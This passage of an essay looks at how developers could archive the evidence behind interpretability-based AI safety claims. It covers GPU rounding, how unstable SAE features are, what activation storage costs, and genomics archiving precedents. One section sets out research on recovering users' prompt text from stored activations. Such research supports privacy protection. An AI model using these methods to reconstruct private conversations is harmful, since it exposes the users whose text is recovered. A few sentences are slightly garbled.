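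Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Their kernels gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every case they tested, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. In full runs of the models, one problem still gave different results. They traced the difference to the attention calculation in the first layer, which they had not fixed and where one GPU differed from the other two by about 0.00000006. Such kernels come close to what an archive needs, but they help only if the developer used them for the original measurement. For older results, a checker could use *Hawkeye*, which imitates the rounding of particular GPUs on ordinary processors. Cooper and colleagues report that it is about ten times slower, but a checker might accept that if the original chips no longer exist.

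A change in the prompt can look like hardware noise. The template that formats prompts for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the models received different prompts on each day. Up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to give different results on different GPUs, but the difference disappeared when they fixed the date. Someone who reruns an archived prompt through the same template in 2036 would, by default, also give the model a different prompt.

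### Retraining an SAE with another seed

Rounding usually changes an activation slightly, but retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to interpret activations can change the result much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights.

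The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

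By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Likewise, if a checker retrained Anthropic's SAE and found no feature for "unsafe and risky code", this would not show that Anthropic had made a mistake, because the new SAE might have divided up the activations differently.

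Cutting the training data to save money makes the original features even harder to recover. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller runs often reconstructed activations almost as well. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. A checker therefore can't use good reconstruction as evidence that a retrained SAE contains the original features. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing reproducibility explicitly whenever a study treats individual features as scientific objects.

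### Are the unstable features important?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights, and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia because the model, SAE size and matching rule all differ.

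The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and the predictions still degraded less. Unstable features more often tracked surface details such as fragments of words. They were less arbitrary than they looked, because although their vectors differed from one SAE to the next, together they covered much the same region of activation space.

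For safety claims, I would be the wrong conclusion to draw that unstable features can be ignored.

Safety claims cannot ignore unstable features. Some safety-relevant features may matter in only one transcript out of a thousand, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about features that rare.

A convincing label doesn't show that a feature is stable, either. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features reappeared across seeds.

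Longer training reduces the share of unstable features but doesn't eliminate them. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE matters more. An older type, which penalises the total activity of its features, had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type at a similar number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

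Developers rarely publish the extra SAEs that such comparisons need. Paulo and Belrose learned from the makers of Gemma Scope, Google's first large open collection of SAEs, that it used the same seed throughout. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes extra seeds for SAEs on four selected layers of each model, but for only one of up to twelve combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. A researcher can use these SAEs to test whether a feature reappears, but has to train new ones to test other layers or combinations.

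### What to record, and how close is close enough

For recomputation, an archive needs a description of the machine as well as the files. *EigenAI* (2026) traces variation to the hardware, the mathematical libraries and the inference engine, among other layers, and concludes that deterministic inference requires a single GPU architecture. The results for linear layers in Cooper and colleagues suggest that this requirement may eventually relax. Until then, the following settings seem worth recording:

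| Setting | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| GPU model, number of GPUs and parallel layout | They affect rounding and the order of addition |
| Versions of the driver, libraries and inference engine | They determine which kernels run |
| Batch size, and whether the kernels are batch-invariant | Other requests can change the result |
| Number format of weights, activations and running sums | Software set to FP32 may use a shorter format for multiplication |
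| The exact input tokens, after formatting | Templates can insert dates or other text |
| The exact output tokens | The checker can replay them |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | The checker needs them to generate new text |

The checker will probably use different hardware and get different numbers, so the archive should include reference activations, saved from a sample of inputs during the original run, and a tolerance for how far a new run may deviate from them. If the saved activations are (3, 1) and the new ones are (3.01, 0.99), the distance between them is about 0.014. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much faithful reruns differ from one another.

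Karvonen and colleagues measured how much results normally vary by running three models on two types of GPU, with two parallel layouts and two inference programs. A run that falls outside this range is suspicious. By comparing compressed activations, they needed as few as two output tokens to detect that the weights had been reduced to 4 bits. They designed the method to check inference providers, so applying it to a safety archive would be a new use.

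Setting the range still takes judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, one of the two inference programs deviated about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because including it would have made real changes harder to detect. A stated tolerance should therefore come with a list of the configurations used to set it. It should also be relative to the typical size of the activations at each layer, which, according to McDougall and colleagues, can differ by orders of magnitude between layers.

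The reported result needs its own tolerance. In the toy example from the first section, a prompt that scores 2.8 against a threshold of 2 stays above it after a small rounding error, but one that scores 1.999 may cross it. Rounding error should barely change an AUROC calculated from hundreds of prompts, but it could change a count of seven flagged turns if one of them scored close to the threshold.

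### Why the recipe cannot replace the tool

A probe calculated as the difference between two averages has no random seed, so anyone with the activations and labels can rebuild it almost exactly. Retraining an SAE may not produce the same features, even with a detailed recipe. McDougall and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and initialisation method, but say only that the main training text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own. A checker can still use their SAEs because they published the weights.

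Recording the seed helps, but small numerical differences during training can still produce a different sparse autoencoder (SAE). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can reproduce trained files bit for bit. A matching hash therefore shows that a checker has the original SAE, but not that the developer trained it as described. The archive needs the SAE's weights so that checkers can recompute results, and the training recipe so that they can judge how the developer made it. The same applies to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

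If a claim depends on one feature, the developer could also keep a few SAEs trained with other seeds and record the closest match to that feature in each. This would require more training and storage, but a checker would not have to train anything to see whether the feature reappears.

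## What it costs to store activations: Gemma Scope and Kimi K2

Prompts, code and probes are small enough for a developer to keep them all, but activations are much larger. A token's ID in the model's vocabulary takes up about four bytes, while a large model computes thousands of numbers for that token at every layer. Keeping the activations from every layer in ordinary cloud storage for two days can cost more than recomputing them. Storing only the weights and the text costs far less, but the activations can then be recomputed only as long as somebody can still run the model.

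### The formula, tested on two projects

The size of a set of activations is a simple product:

```
bytes = tokens × layers × sites per layer × width × bytes per number
```

A site is a place within a layer where researchers read activations, and the width is how many numbers the model holds there for each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how they trained the first of Google's two large collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They read three sites per layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the step that follows it, and the running total to which both steps add. For one site in Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, they saved 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per number:

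```
8,000,000,000 × 1 × 1 × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 115,000,000,000,000 bytes
```

That is 115 terabytes (TB), or 104 tebibytes (TiB, about 1.1 TB each). Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB. The model's weights would take up less than 40 gigabytes at the same precision, roughly a three-thousandth as much.

The formula gives about 18 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each) for all three sites in the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, if every site has the model's full width. The reported figure is 17 PiB. The whole project stored about 20 PiB, because some SAEs needed twice as many tokens and a few were for a 27-billion-weight model. In a 2025 blog post announcing the second collection, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much, but doesn't say how much of it was activations.

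The second test uses Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a trillion openly released weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an overnight run that saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168, so the activations would take 43 TB at 2 bytes per number. Goodfire doesn't state the number format, but 2 bytes is common and fits the reported size of about 33 TB after compression, which would be a saving of 23%.

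Both projects needed billions of tokens because they were training SAEs. A checker who has the finished SAE needs only the activations behind the claim, which can be far fewer than the SAE was trained on.

### Keeping track of which token is which

A checker can do little with activations without a record of which token each one belongs to. Goodfire had to reconstruct this record because the software that runs large models gets much of its speed by rearranging its input. It joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and cuts long prompts into chunks that it processes at different times.

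Suppose a batch contains five tokens from document A followed by three from document B, and the first 4,096 tokens of B were processed in an earlier batch. The sixth row of activations then belongs to token 4,097 of B, but nothing in the row identifies the document or position. Goodfire wrote a program that splits each batch back into documents and labels every piece with a sequence ID, a token offset and a chunk index. The server's bookkeeping fields were also easy to misread, because some, such as the sequence length, mean different things when the model is processing a prompt and when it is generating text.

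Kimi K2 runs on eight GPUs that each hold a slice of the weights, so activations copied from one GPU before all eight combine their work are only partial results. Goodfire copied the activations just after that step.

If the offsets were off by one position, each activation would be attached to the neighbouring token. The file's hash would still match, because the mistake happened before the deposit. One token could matter for a finding about timing, such as Anthropic's report that cheating features became active once a leaked answer appeared. It is worth rerunning a few transcripts before archiving anything, because comparing the new activations with the stored ones would reveal the error.

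Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million for SAE training. Shuffling does no harm when an SAE processes one vector at a time, but a safety archive that copied this procedure would first need to label each vector with its source token.

### The bill for an audit

An audit of Kimi K2 might cover 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. The text takes up 0.4 GB if each token is stored as a four-byte number. Activations from one site in one layer take up 1.4 TB, and those from one site in each of the 61 layers take up 87 TB. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so recomputing the activations would take about two hours.

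That speed is for saving one layer's activations. Saving all 61 layers at the same pace would require writing 12 gigabytes per second, which few disks can do. But a checker who only wants probe scores can calculate them during the run and discard the activations.

CloudZero, which sells cloud cost management software, lists Amazon's storage prices as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for its standard service and $0.00099 for its cheapest, Glacier Deep Archive. Data in Deep Archive can take two days to retrieve. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists a reserved Amazon machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs at $47.76 an hour, or about $95 for two hours.

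Goodfire does not name its GPUs, so the cost of the run is an estimate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median across many providers of $1.60 per GPU-hour for chips from 2020 to 2023, the group that includes the H100. At that rate the run would cost about $25. At the high end, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed eight newer B200 chips at $98.84 an hour before its October update. The run would cost nearly $200 at that price if the B200s were no faster than the GPUs Goodfire used.

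At constant prices, the costs come to roughly the following:

| What the archive pays for | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (1.4 TB), standard storage | $400 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| One layer, Deep Archive | $17 | $170 | $510 |
| All 61 layers (87 TB), standard storage | $24,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| All 61 layers, Deep Archive | $1,000 | $10,000 | $31,000 |
| The weights (2 TB at 2 bytes each), standard storage | $550 | $5,500 | $17,000 |
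| The weights, Deep Archive | $24 | $240 | $710 |
| One recomputation every year, without storing weights | $95 | $950 | $2,800 |

Amazon would actually charge several per cent less, because it bills in slightly larger gigabytes and discounts large volumes. Retrieval and transfer cost extra. Retrieving all 61 layers from Deep Archive costs about $220 at the slowest and cheapest rate, more than twice the cost of recomputing them. Reading them at one gibibyte per second, the minimum Lieberum and colleagues needed to keep a single SAE supplied with data, would take almost 23 hours.

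These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models. The table leaves out the wages of whoever has to get a ten-year-old model running again, and those wages could easily exceed most of the other costs.

### When storing is cheaper than recomputing

Lieberum and colleagues favored storing activations over regenerating them. By their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. At constant prices, storing them for ten times as long would cost no more than one regeneration, so the break-even point comes no sooner than 100 days at the low end of their range and 1,000 days at the high end.

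They were calculating for their own infrastructure and warn that the exact numbers depend on it and on the model, although they expect the relationship to hold in general. For the Kimi audit at the prices above, it holds only in some cases:

| What the archive stores | Time until storage costs as much as one recomputation |
|---|---|
| One layer, standard storage | 87 days |
| One layer, Deep Archive | 5.6 years |
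| All 61 layers, standard storage | 1.4 days |
| All 61 layers, Deep Archive | 33 days |

Saving 61 layers instead of one multiplies the storage bill by 61 but adds little to the cost of the computation, because a single pass through the model produces the activations of every layer.

Lieberum and colleagues reused the same stored activations to train SAEs with different settings, which saved regenerating them each time. They note that generating activations as needed would be better if the settings were known in advance, or if disks were too small or too slow. A safety archive, by contrast, might be used for only one check in ten years, in which case keeping one layer's activations in standard storage costs about 40 times as much as recomputing them. Recomputing requires keeping the weights, but one copy is enough for every claim about the same model.

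A 30-year budget should not assume constant prices. If storage became 10% cheaper every year, 30 years of it would cost less than ten times the first year's bill. But GPU prices do not always fall. AWS lists its eight-H100 machine at $31.46 an hour in March 2025, and the October 2026 price is about 50% higher. InfoQ (2026) describes one of the increases in between, which the cloud economist Corey Quinn called a policy decision rather than a response to supply and demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% and that the same surge in demand pushed up the price of memory chips. The prices of older chips may be a better guide for an archive, since someone checking a claim in 2036 won't need the latest ones. Sarı's median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 per GPU-hour between October 2024 and November 2026.

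Keeping the weights and inputs is therefore the sensible default for a model that will remain runnable, especially if a checker might want to look at any layer. The checker can also run new prompts, which saved activations alone don't allow. Recomputed activations will differ slightly from the originals, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the archive should also include a small reference set of the original activations.

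The cost comparison no longer matters if the developer has deleted the weights or no available machine can run them, because saved activations would then be the only internal evidence left. In the Kimi example, storing one layer in Deep Archive for ten years costs $170, which seems cheap insurance for a layer that a claim depends on.

Saving activations can take less space than saving the model. Anthropic based its findings about Mythos Preview on several early versions. A developer that used ten snapshots of a trillion-weight model would need 20 TB to store their weights at 2 bytes per weight. One layer of activations for 10,000 transcripts split among those snapshots would take 1.4 TB. If the developer doesn't plan to keep the snapshots, it could save the activations instead, though they support fewer kinds of check.

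### Storing less

The most direct way to save space is to keep fewer tokens. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic scored 300 tokens per transcript. Storing 300 per transcript in the Kimi audit would reduce one layer from 1.4 TB to 43 GB, and all 61 layers to 2.6 TB. A random sample is enough to estimate how common a property is, but it easily misses short events. If a feature is active on 10 tokens out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 74% of the time. A developer could address this by keeping every token of the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, as long as the archive records which group each transcript belongs to.

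Storing activations at lower precision also saves space. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes per number. If the model passes 2-byte numbers from layer to layer, saving them in 2 bytes loses nothing. Using 1 byte would halve the storage for the Kimi layer again, to about 0.7 TB, but it discards information and can move a borderline probe score across its threshold. Genomics archives accept a similar loss when they round the quality scores attached to DNA data. The developer can easily measure the effect by recalculating the reported result from the rounded numbers before deleting the originals.

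Storing only the active SAE features saves much more space. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups its SAEs by how many features are active per token. The sparsest group has 10 to 20, and the densest has 90 to 150. If 60 features are active and each takes 6 bytes to store its index and strength, a token takes up 360 bytes instead of 14,336. The Kimi layer would shrink to 36 gigabytes. The archive would also need the SAE itself, which takes up about 7.5 gigabytes for activations of this width if it has 262,000 features.

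Everything the SAE failed to capture is lost. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs introduce errors and miss some features that wider SAEs find. Nobody can train a reliable new probe for a property that the SAE left out, and an SAE trained with another seed might have left out something else. Google DeepMind has already made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so a checker in 2036 may well prefer a method that does not exist yet and that needs the full activations.

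Storing only probe scores takes the least space. At three 2-byte scores per token, the whole audit needs 0.6 gigabytes. A checker could use the scores to try other thresholds and counting rules, as Noël did with published scores, but could not find out whether the probe was any good.

### Recovering the text from the activations

A developer that cannot share conversations cannot share the activations from them either, because others can recover the text from the activations.

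Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. The difference between the two prompts' activations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. They constructed weights for which the difference is not zero, which rules out the first possibility, and showed that ordinary training does not push a model into the thin set. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, but the team found no identical activations in about five billion comparisons between prompts.

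They also built an algorithm that recovers the text from its activations. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then does the same for the second, and so on. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates at random took over an hour.

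Rounding does little to protect the prompt. The algorithm tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and it recovered every token when Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of two larger models to 4 bits. They describe stored activations as "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to activations and prompts.

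*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and, with the widest search, recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most of the errors were in common function words, and content words were recovered almost perfectly. A wrong token increases the mismatch with the saved activations by many orders of magnitude, so an attacker can tell a good reconstruction from a bad one without seeing the original text.

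In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked much longer texts. They recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The recovered text scored 87 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. One of the attackers they consider is a safety auditor who has permission to see activations and secretly keeps a copy.

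Withholding the weights makes the attack harder but does not stop it. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model to translate activations back into text, using only their own texts and the activations those texts produced. This translator scored 91 on mental-health conversations and 60 on programming prompts, which were less like its training data, when tested against a Llama model with 70 billion weights. An outside auditor who can submit texts and see the resulting activations could do the same.

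Sampling tokens does not solve the problem either, because each activation carries information about the text before it. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) recovered about half the words of a 16-token passage from the activations at its last token alone. They recovered a smaller share of longer passages, although the general meaning survived better than the wording. Storing activations for only 300 tokens of a long conversation would therefore hide some details but probably not the subject.

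Dong and colleagues tested several defences, including adding noise and setting a random share of the activations to zero. The defences either failed to stop the attack or left the model unable to answer general-knowledge questions. That test is too strict for an archive, because archived activations don't need to produce answers. A probe might still work on activations too noisy for the model to use, but Dong and colleagues did not test this. Deliberate noise would also complicate every later numerical comparison.

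For now, an archive should give activations the same access rules and deletion dates as the conversations they came from. If a user has the right to have a conversation deleted, the archive must delete the activations along with the text. Audits in which another model wrote the prompts pose less of a problem because no user's privacy is at stake, so a developer could keep those activations for decades. They still need some protection, because a leak could reveal the test scenarios to developers of later models.

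## Genomics: sequence archives and the Duke cancer-test scandal

Genomics, the large-scale study of genes, produces data that resemble activations. The files are large, they mean little without a record of how someone made them, and they can reveal private facts about people. Biologists have written standards for describing such data, and public funders pay for archives to keep them. Even so, between 2007 and 2010 doctors at Duke University in North Carolina enrolled cancer patients in trials that chose treatments using faulty tests of gene activity. Two statisticians at another cancer centre were able to expose many of the errors largely because much of the underlying data was public.

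### Six things to record about an experiment

A microarray is a small slide with thousands of spots of DNA. Each spot captures the RNA that cells make from one gene, and a scanner photographs the slide to measure how active each gene is. By 2001 laboratories were publishing these measurements in many formats, often without the information needed to judge them. *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues, 2001) proposed a minimum record with six parts. The right-hand column below lists a suggested counterpart to each part for a white-box finding, though these counterparts are not part of any standard.

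| Part of MIAME | What biologists record | Possible counterpart for a white-box finding |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | The variables tested, the replicates, and which sample went on which array | The claim, the conditions compared, and which prompts went through which snapshot |
| Array design | Each array, and the DNA at every spot | The probe or SAE, and the layer it reads |
| Samples | Organism, cell type, treatments and preparation | The prompts, how someone made them, and the snapshot |
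| Hybridizations | Laboratory conditions such as temperature, time and volume | Hardware, software versions, number format and batch size |
| Measurements | Scanned images, the numbers read from them, and the final table of gene activity | Activations, scores per token, and the published percentages |
| Normalization controls | The method for making arrays comparable, and the control spots | Calibration sets, control vectors and thresholds |

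MIAME specifies the content of a record but not its file format, and biologists may use any method as long as they describe it. Where no agreed vocabulary exists, they write down a qualifier, a value and a source. Brazma and colleagues give the example of "cell type", "epithelial", and the anatomy textbook that defines the term. A developer could describe an SAE feature in the same way, with "feature label", "unsafe and risky code", and the name of the person or model that chose the label. MIAME also lets biologists describe a standard array once and refer to that description afterwards. A developer could likewise describe a snapshot once and refer to that description in every claim about it.

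Brazma and colleagues allowed companies that sell arrays to keep the exact DNA at each spot secret if they disclosed the reference sequence it was derived from. They did not consider this ideal, because the exact DNA can affect the results. A similar concession for SAEs, in which a developer disclosed the training recipe but not the weights, would be a bigger problem for a checker, because retraining with another seed can produce different features.

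Machines that read DNA directly have since taken over much of the work of microarrays. The society behind MIAME responded with a proposal for sequencing experiments, called MINSEQE. It has five items:

- the samples and the conditions under study
- the raw reads from each sample
- the processed results behind the conclusions
- a summary of the experiment that links each file to its sample
- the laboratory and data-processing protocols

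The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs one of the main archives for both kinds of data. According to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, the archive's submission procedures follow the two checklists, so depositors who supply everything requested comply automatically. A complete record can still contain errors.

### Accession numbers and versions

Sequence archives give every deposited object a permanent identifier, called an accession number. *Decentralized nanopore genomics reveals diverse Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a study of bacteria in a New Zealand hospital, has the project number PRJNA1332379. Its raw data are in 157 runs, numbered SRR35539550 to SRR35539706. The genomes assembled from these data have separate numbers.

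A run contains the sequencing machine's output files. It points to an experiment record, which describes how the laboratory prepared the DNA and which machine it used. The experiment points to a sample record, which describes the organism or tissue. A study record groups these records and, in the European archive, controls when the data become public, according to *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025*. Activation files could have the same structure, with each file pointing to a record of the prompts and settings, which would point to a record of the snapshot.

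Assembled genomes also have version numbers. A table in *Catheter-Associated Soft Tissue Infection Caused by Pantoea piersonii* lists the assembly GCF_055704995.1 with the sample SAMN56255786. A corrected assembly would end in ".2", and the archive would keep the old one for anyone checking earlier work. Numbering each snapshot of Mythos Preview would let outsiders see which of Anthropic's findings concern the same weights, even if Anthropic never released those weights.

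### How large the archives are, and who pays

The European Nucleotide Archive exchanges data with its American and Japanese partners. In January 2025 it held 108 petabases (108 million billion DNA letters) of raw data, of which 67 petabases were public. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* estimates that the total doubles about every 45 months, or roughly 20% growth a year. The Japanese archive provided 19.4 petabytes of raw sequencing files in August 2024, according to *DDBJ update in 2024*. The first Gemma Scope project alone stored about 20 pebibytes, which is slightly more, so a public archive that accepted every activation would soon outgrow the DNA archives.

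Public funding does not guarantee that an archive will last. In February 2011, NCBI announced that it would phase out the Sequence Read Archive, the American archive for raw reads, because of budget constraints. Its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later found the money to keep the archive running. *Essential nucleic acid omics* reports that the archive added 25.6 petabases from 2012 to 2021. The partner archives offered some protection because they held copies of public data and had other funders. No partner archive holds the weights of a closed model, so they may not outlast the company that trained them unless an outside institution keeps a copy.

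### What biologists stopped keeping

The working group behind MIAME disagreed only about raw images, which a majority wanted to require and a considerable minority did not. Images take up a lot of disk space, but the software that turns them into numbers can affect the conclusions. Brazma and colleagues included the requirement and noted that the community might revisit it as methods matured. NCBI's current guidelines list CEL files as an example of raw microarray data. These files contain intensities that software has already calculated from the image, so researchers can now comply without depositing the image.

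Sequencing laboratories also usually discard their machines' images. They keep the reads, which are short strings of DNA letters with a quality score for each letter:

```
Q = −10 × log10(probability that the letter is wrong)
```

A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance of error, and a score of 30 means 1 in 1,000. The scores take up more space than the letters. In a read of 150 letters, the letters need 300 bits, because 2 bits are enough to distinguish A, C, G and T. With 40 possible scores, each score needs 6 bits, or 900 bits for the read. Rounding the scores to eight levels, as many sequencing machines now do, reduces this to 450 bits.

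The CRAM file format also saves space on the letters. Human genomes are mostly alike, so software can match each read to a published reference genome and store only its position and any differences. A position among three billion letters takes 32 bits. If one letter differs from the reference, its place in the read takes 8 bits and the new letter takes 2. The total is 42 bits, compared with 300 for storing every letter of the read. CRAM then compresses these numbers further, so real files are even smaller.

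Decoding a CRAM file usually requires the reference genome used to compress it, so the file includes a checksum that identifies that genome. Archiving a model's weights and text instead of its activations is similar, with the model as the reference and a hash to identify its weights. But anyone can download the human reference genome, while a closed model's weights may exist only inside one company.

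Biologists could round quality scores because many common analyses tolerate it. Interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement about which parts of an activation they can discard. But a tissue sample eventually runs out, while a developer that still has the weights can rerun a prompt as often as it likes.

### Keeping data that cannot be public

A genome can identify a person and reveal their risk of disease, so archives restrict access to much of their human data. The main controlled-access archives are the American dbGaP and the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA). Anyone can read a description of a study, but researchers who want data on individual participants must apply and state their purpose. A data access committee decides on each application, and successful applicants agree to conditions on how they use the data.

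This arrangement would suit activations from private conversations, because others can turn them back into text. The description of a claim, the list of files and their hashes could be public, while people would have to apply for access to the activations.

NIH committees decide who can access data in dbGaP, whereas the institutions that deposit data in EGA are responsible for their own access committees. If an AI archive copied EGA's arrangement, a developer could refuse its critics access. An independent committee would be harder to set up, but its refusals would be more credible.

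### Recording the analysis as well as the data

Sequence archives describe how a laboratory produced its data in more detail than how it analysed them. BioCompute Objects, a format for documenting analyses, partly fill this gap. The engineering association IEEE adopted the format as a standard, IEEE 2791-2020. Each object is a structured text file with sections for the purpose of the analysis, its provenance, the steps in order, the software environment, and the input and output files. Optional sections record the settings and the expected errors. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical tests, announced its support for using the format in submissions.

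The section on expected errors would be a natural place for a developer to state the tolerance for recomputed activations, and it should be mandatory for this purpose.

### Required deposits that others could not use

In 2002 the Nature journals began requiring researchers to deposit microarray data in a public archive before submitting a paper, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would require compliance with the MIAME standard for most papers but would be less strict about deposits. *Microarray Data Standards* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004) argued that data must be available in a form that lets others independently evaluate the basic conclusions. Brazma (2009) reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment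 (MIAME)* that most scientific journals had adopted the standard by 2009.

Many results still could not be reproduced. Ioannidis and colleagues examined 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to repeat one table or figure from each paper. They reproduced two of the analyses, reproduced six partially or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce ten. The main reason for failure was missing data, and most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or its processing. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) point out in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that the journal already required authors to deposit all their raw data.

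Other researchers had similar trouble reusing data. *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, a study of muscle tissue from the womb, identified ten earlier microarray studies for comparison but could obtain raw data for only two. Many depositors to sequence archives had not described where their samples came from, so as late as 2011 nobody could reliably retrieve every sequence from soil in a particular region.

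An audit rule that only requires AI developers to deposit files could have the same result. A better test is whether someone outside the original team can reproduce the reported number from the deposit. This test works best soon after the deposit, when the developer can still find a missing file or explain an ambiguous label.

### Reconstructing the Duke tests

In 2006 a Duke team that included Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins published a method for predicting which cancer drugs would help a patient. They started with a public panel of 60 lab-grown cancer cell lines. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a classifier on those genes. The classifier then used the gene activity in a patient's tumour to predict how the patient would respond to the drug. Researchers train a probe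 on two sets of prompts in roughly the same way.

Colleagues of the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked them to examine it. Baggerly and Coombes couldn't reproduce the results from the published description, so they tried to infer what the Duke team had done. They call this "forensic bioinformatics".

The Duke team had posted a table for the drug doxorubicin with 22 columns for training cells and 122 for test patients, but no row or column names. Baggerly and Coombes experimented with the public cell data to work out how the team had rescaled and rounded the numbers. They then applied the same steps to the public data and compared the two tables row by row. All 8,958 rows matched perfectly, which revealed the identity of every training column. The "sensitive" group included NCI/ADR-RES, a cell type named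 for its resistance to adriamycin, another name for doxorubicin. The team had reversed the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels. A classifier trained this way would tend to recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

In the test data, only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. In 2008 the Duke team published a correction and replaced the table with a list of 95 samples. Only 80 of these were distinct, and six of the duplicated samples had both labels. Baggerly and Coombes could still examine the original table because they had kept a copy.

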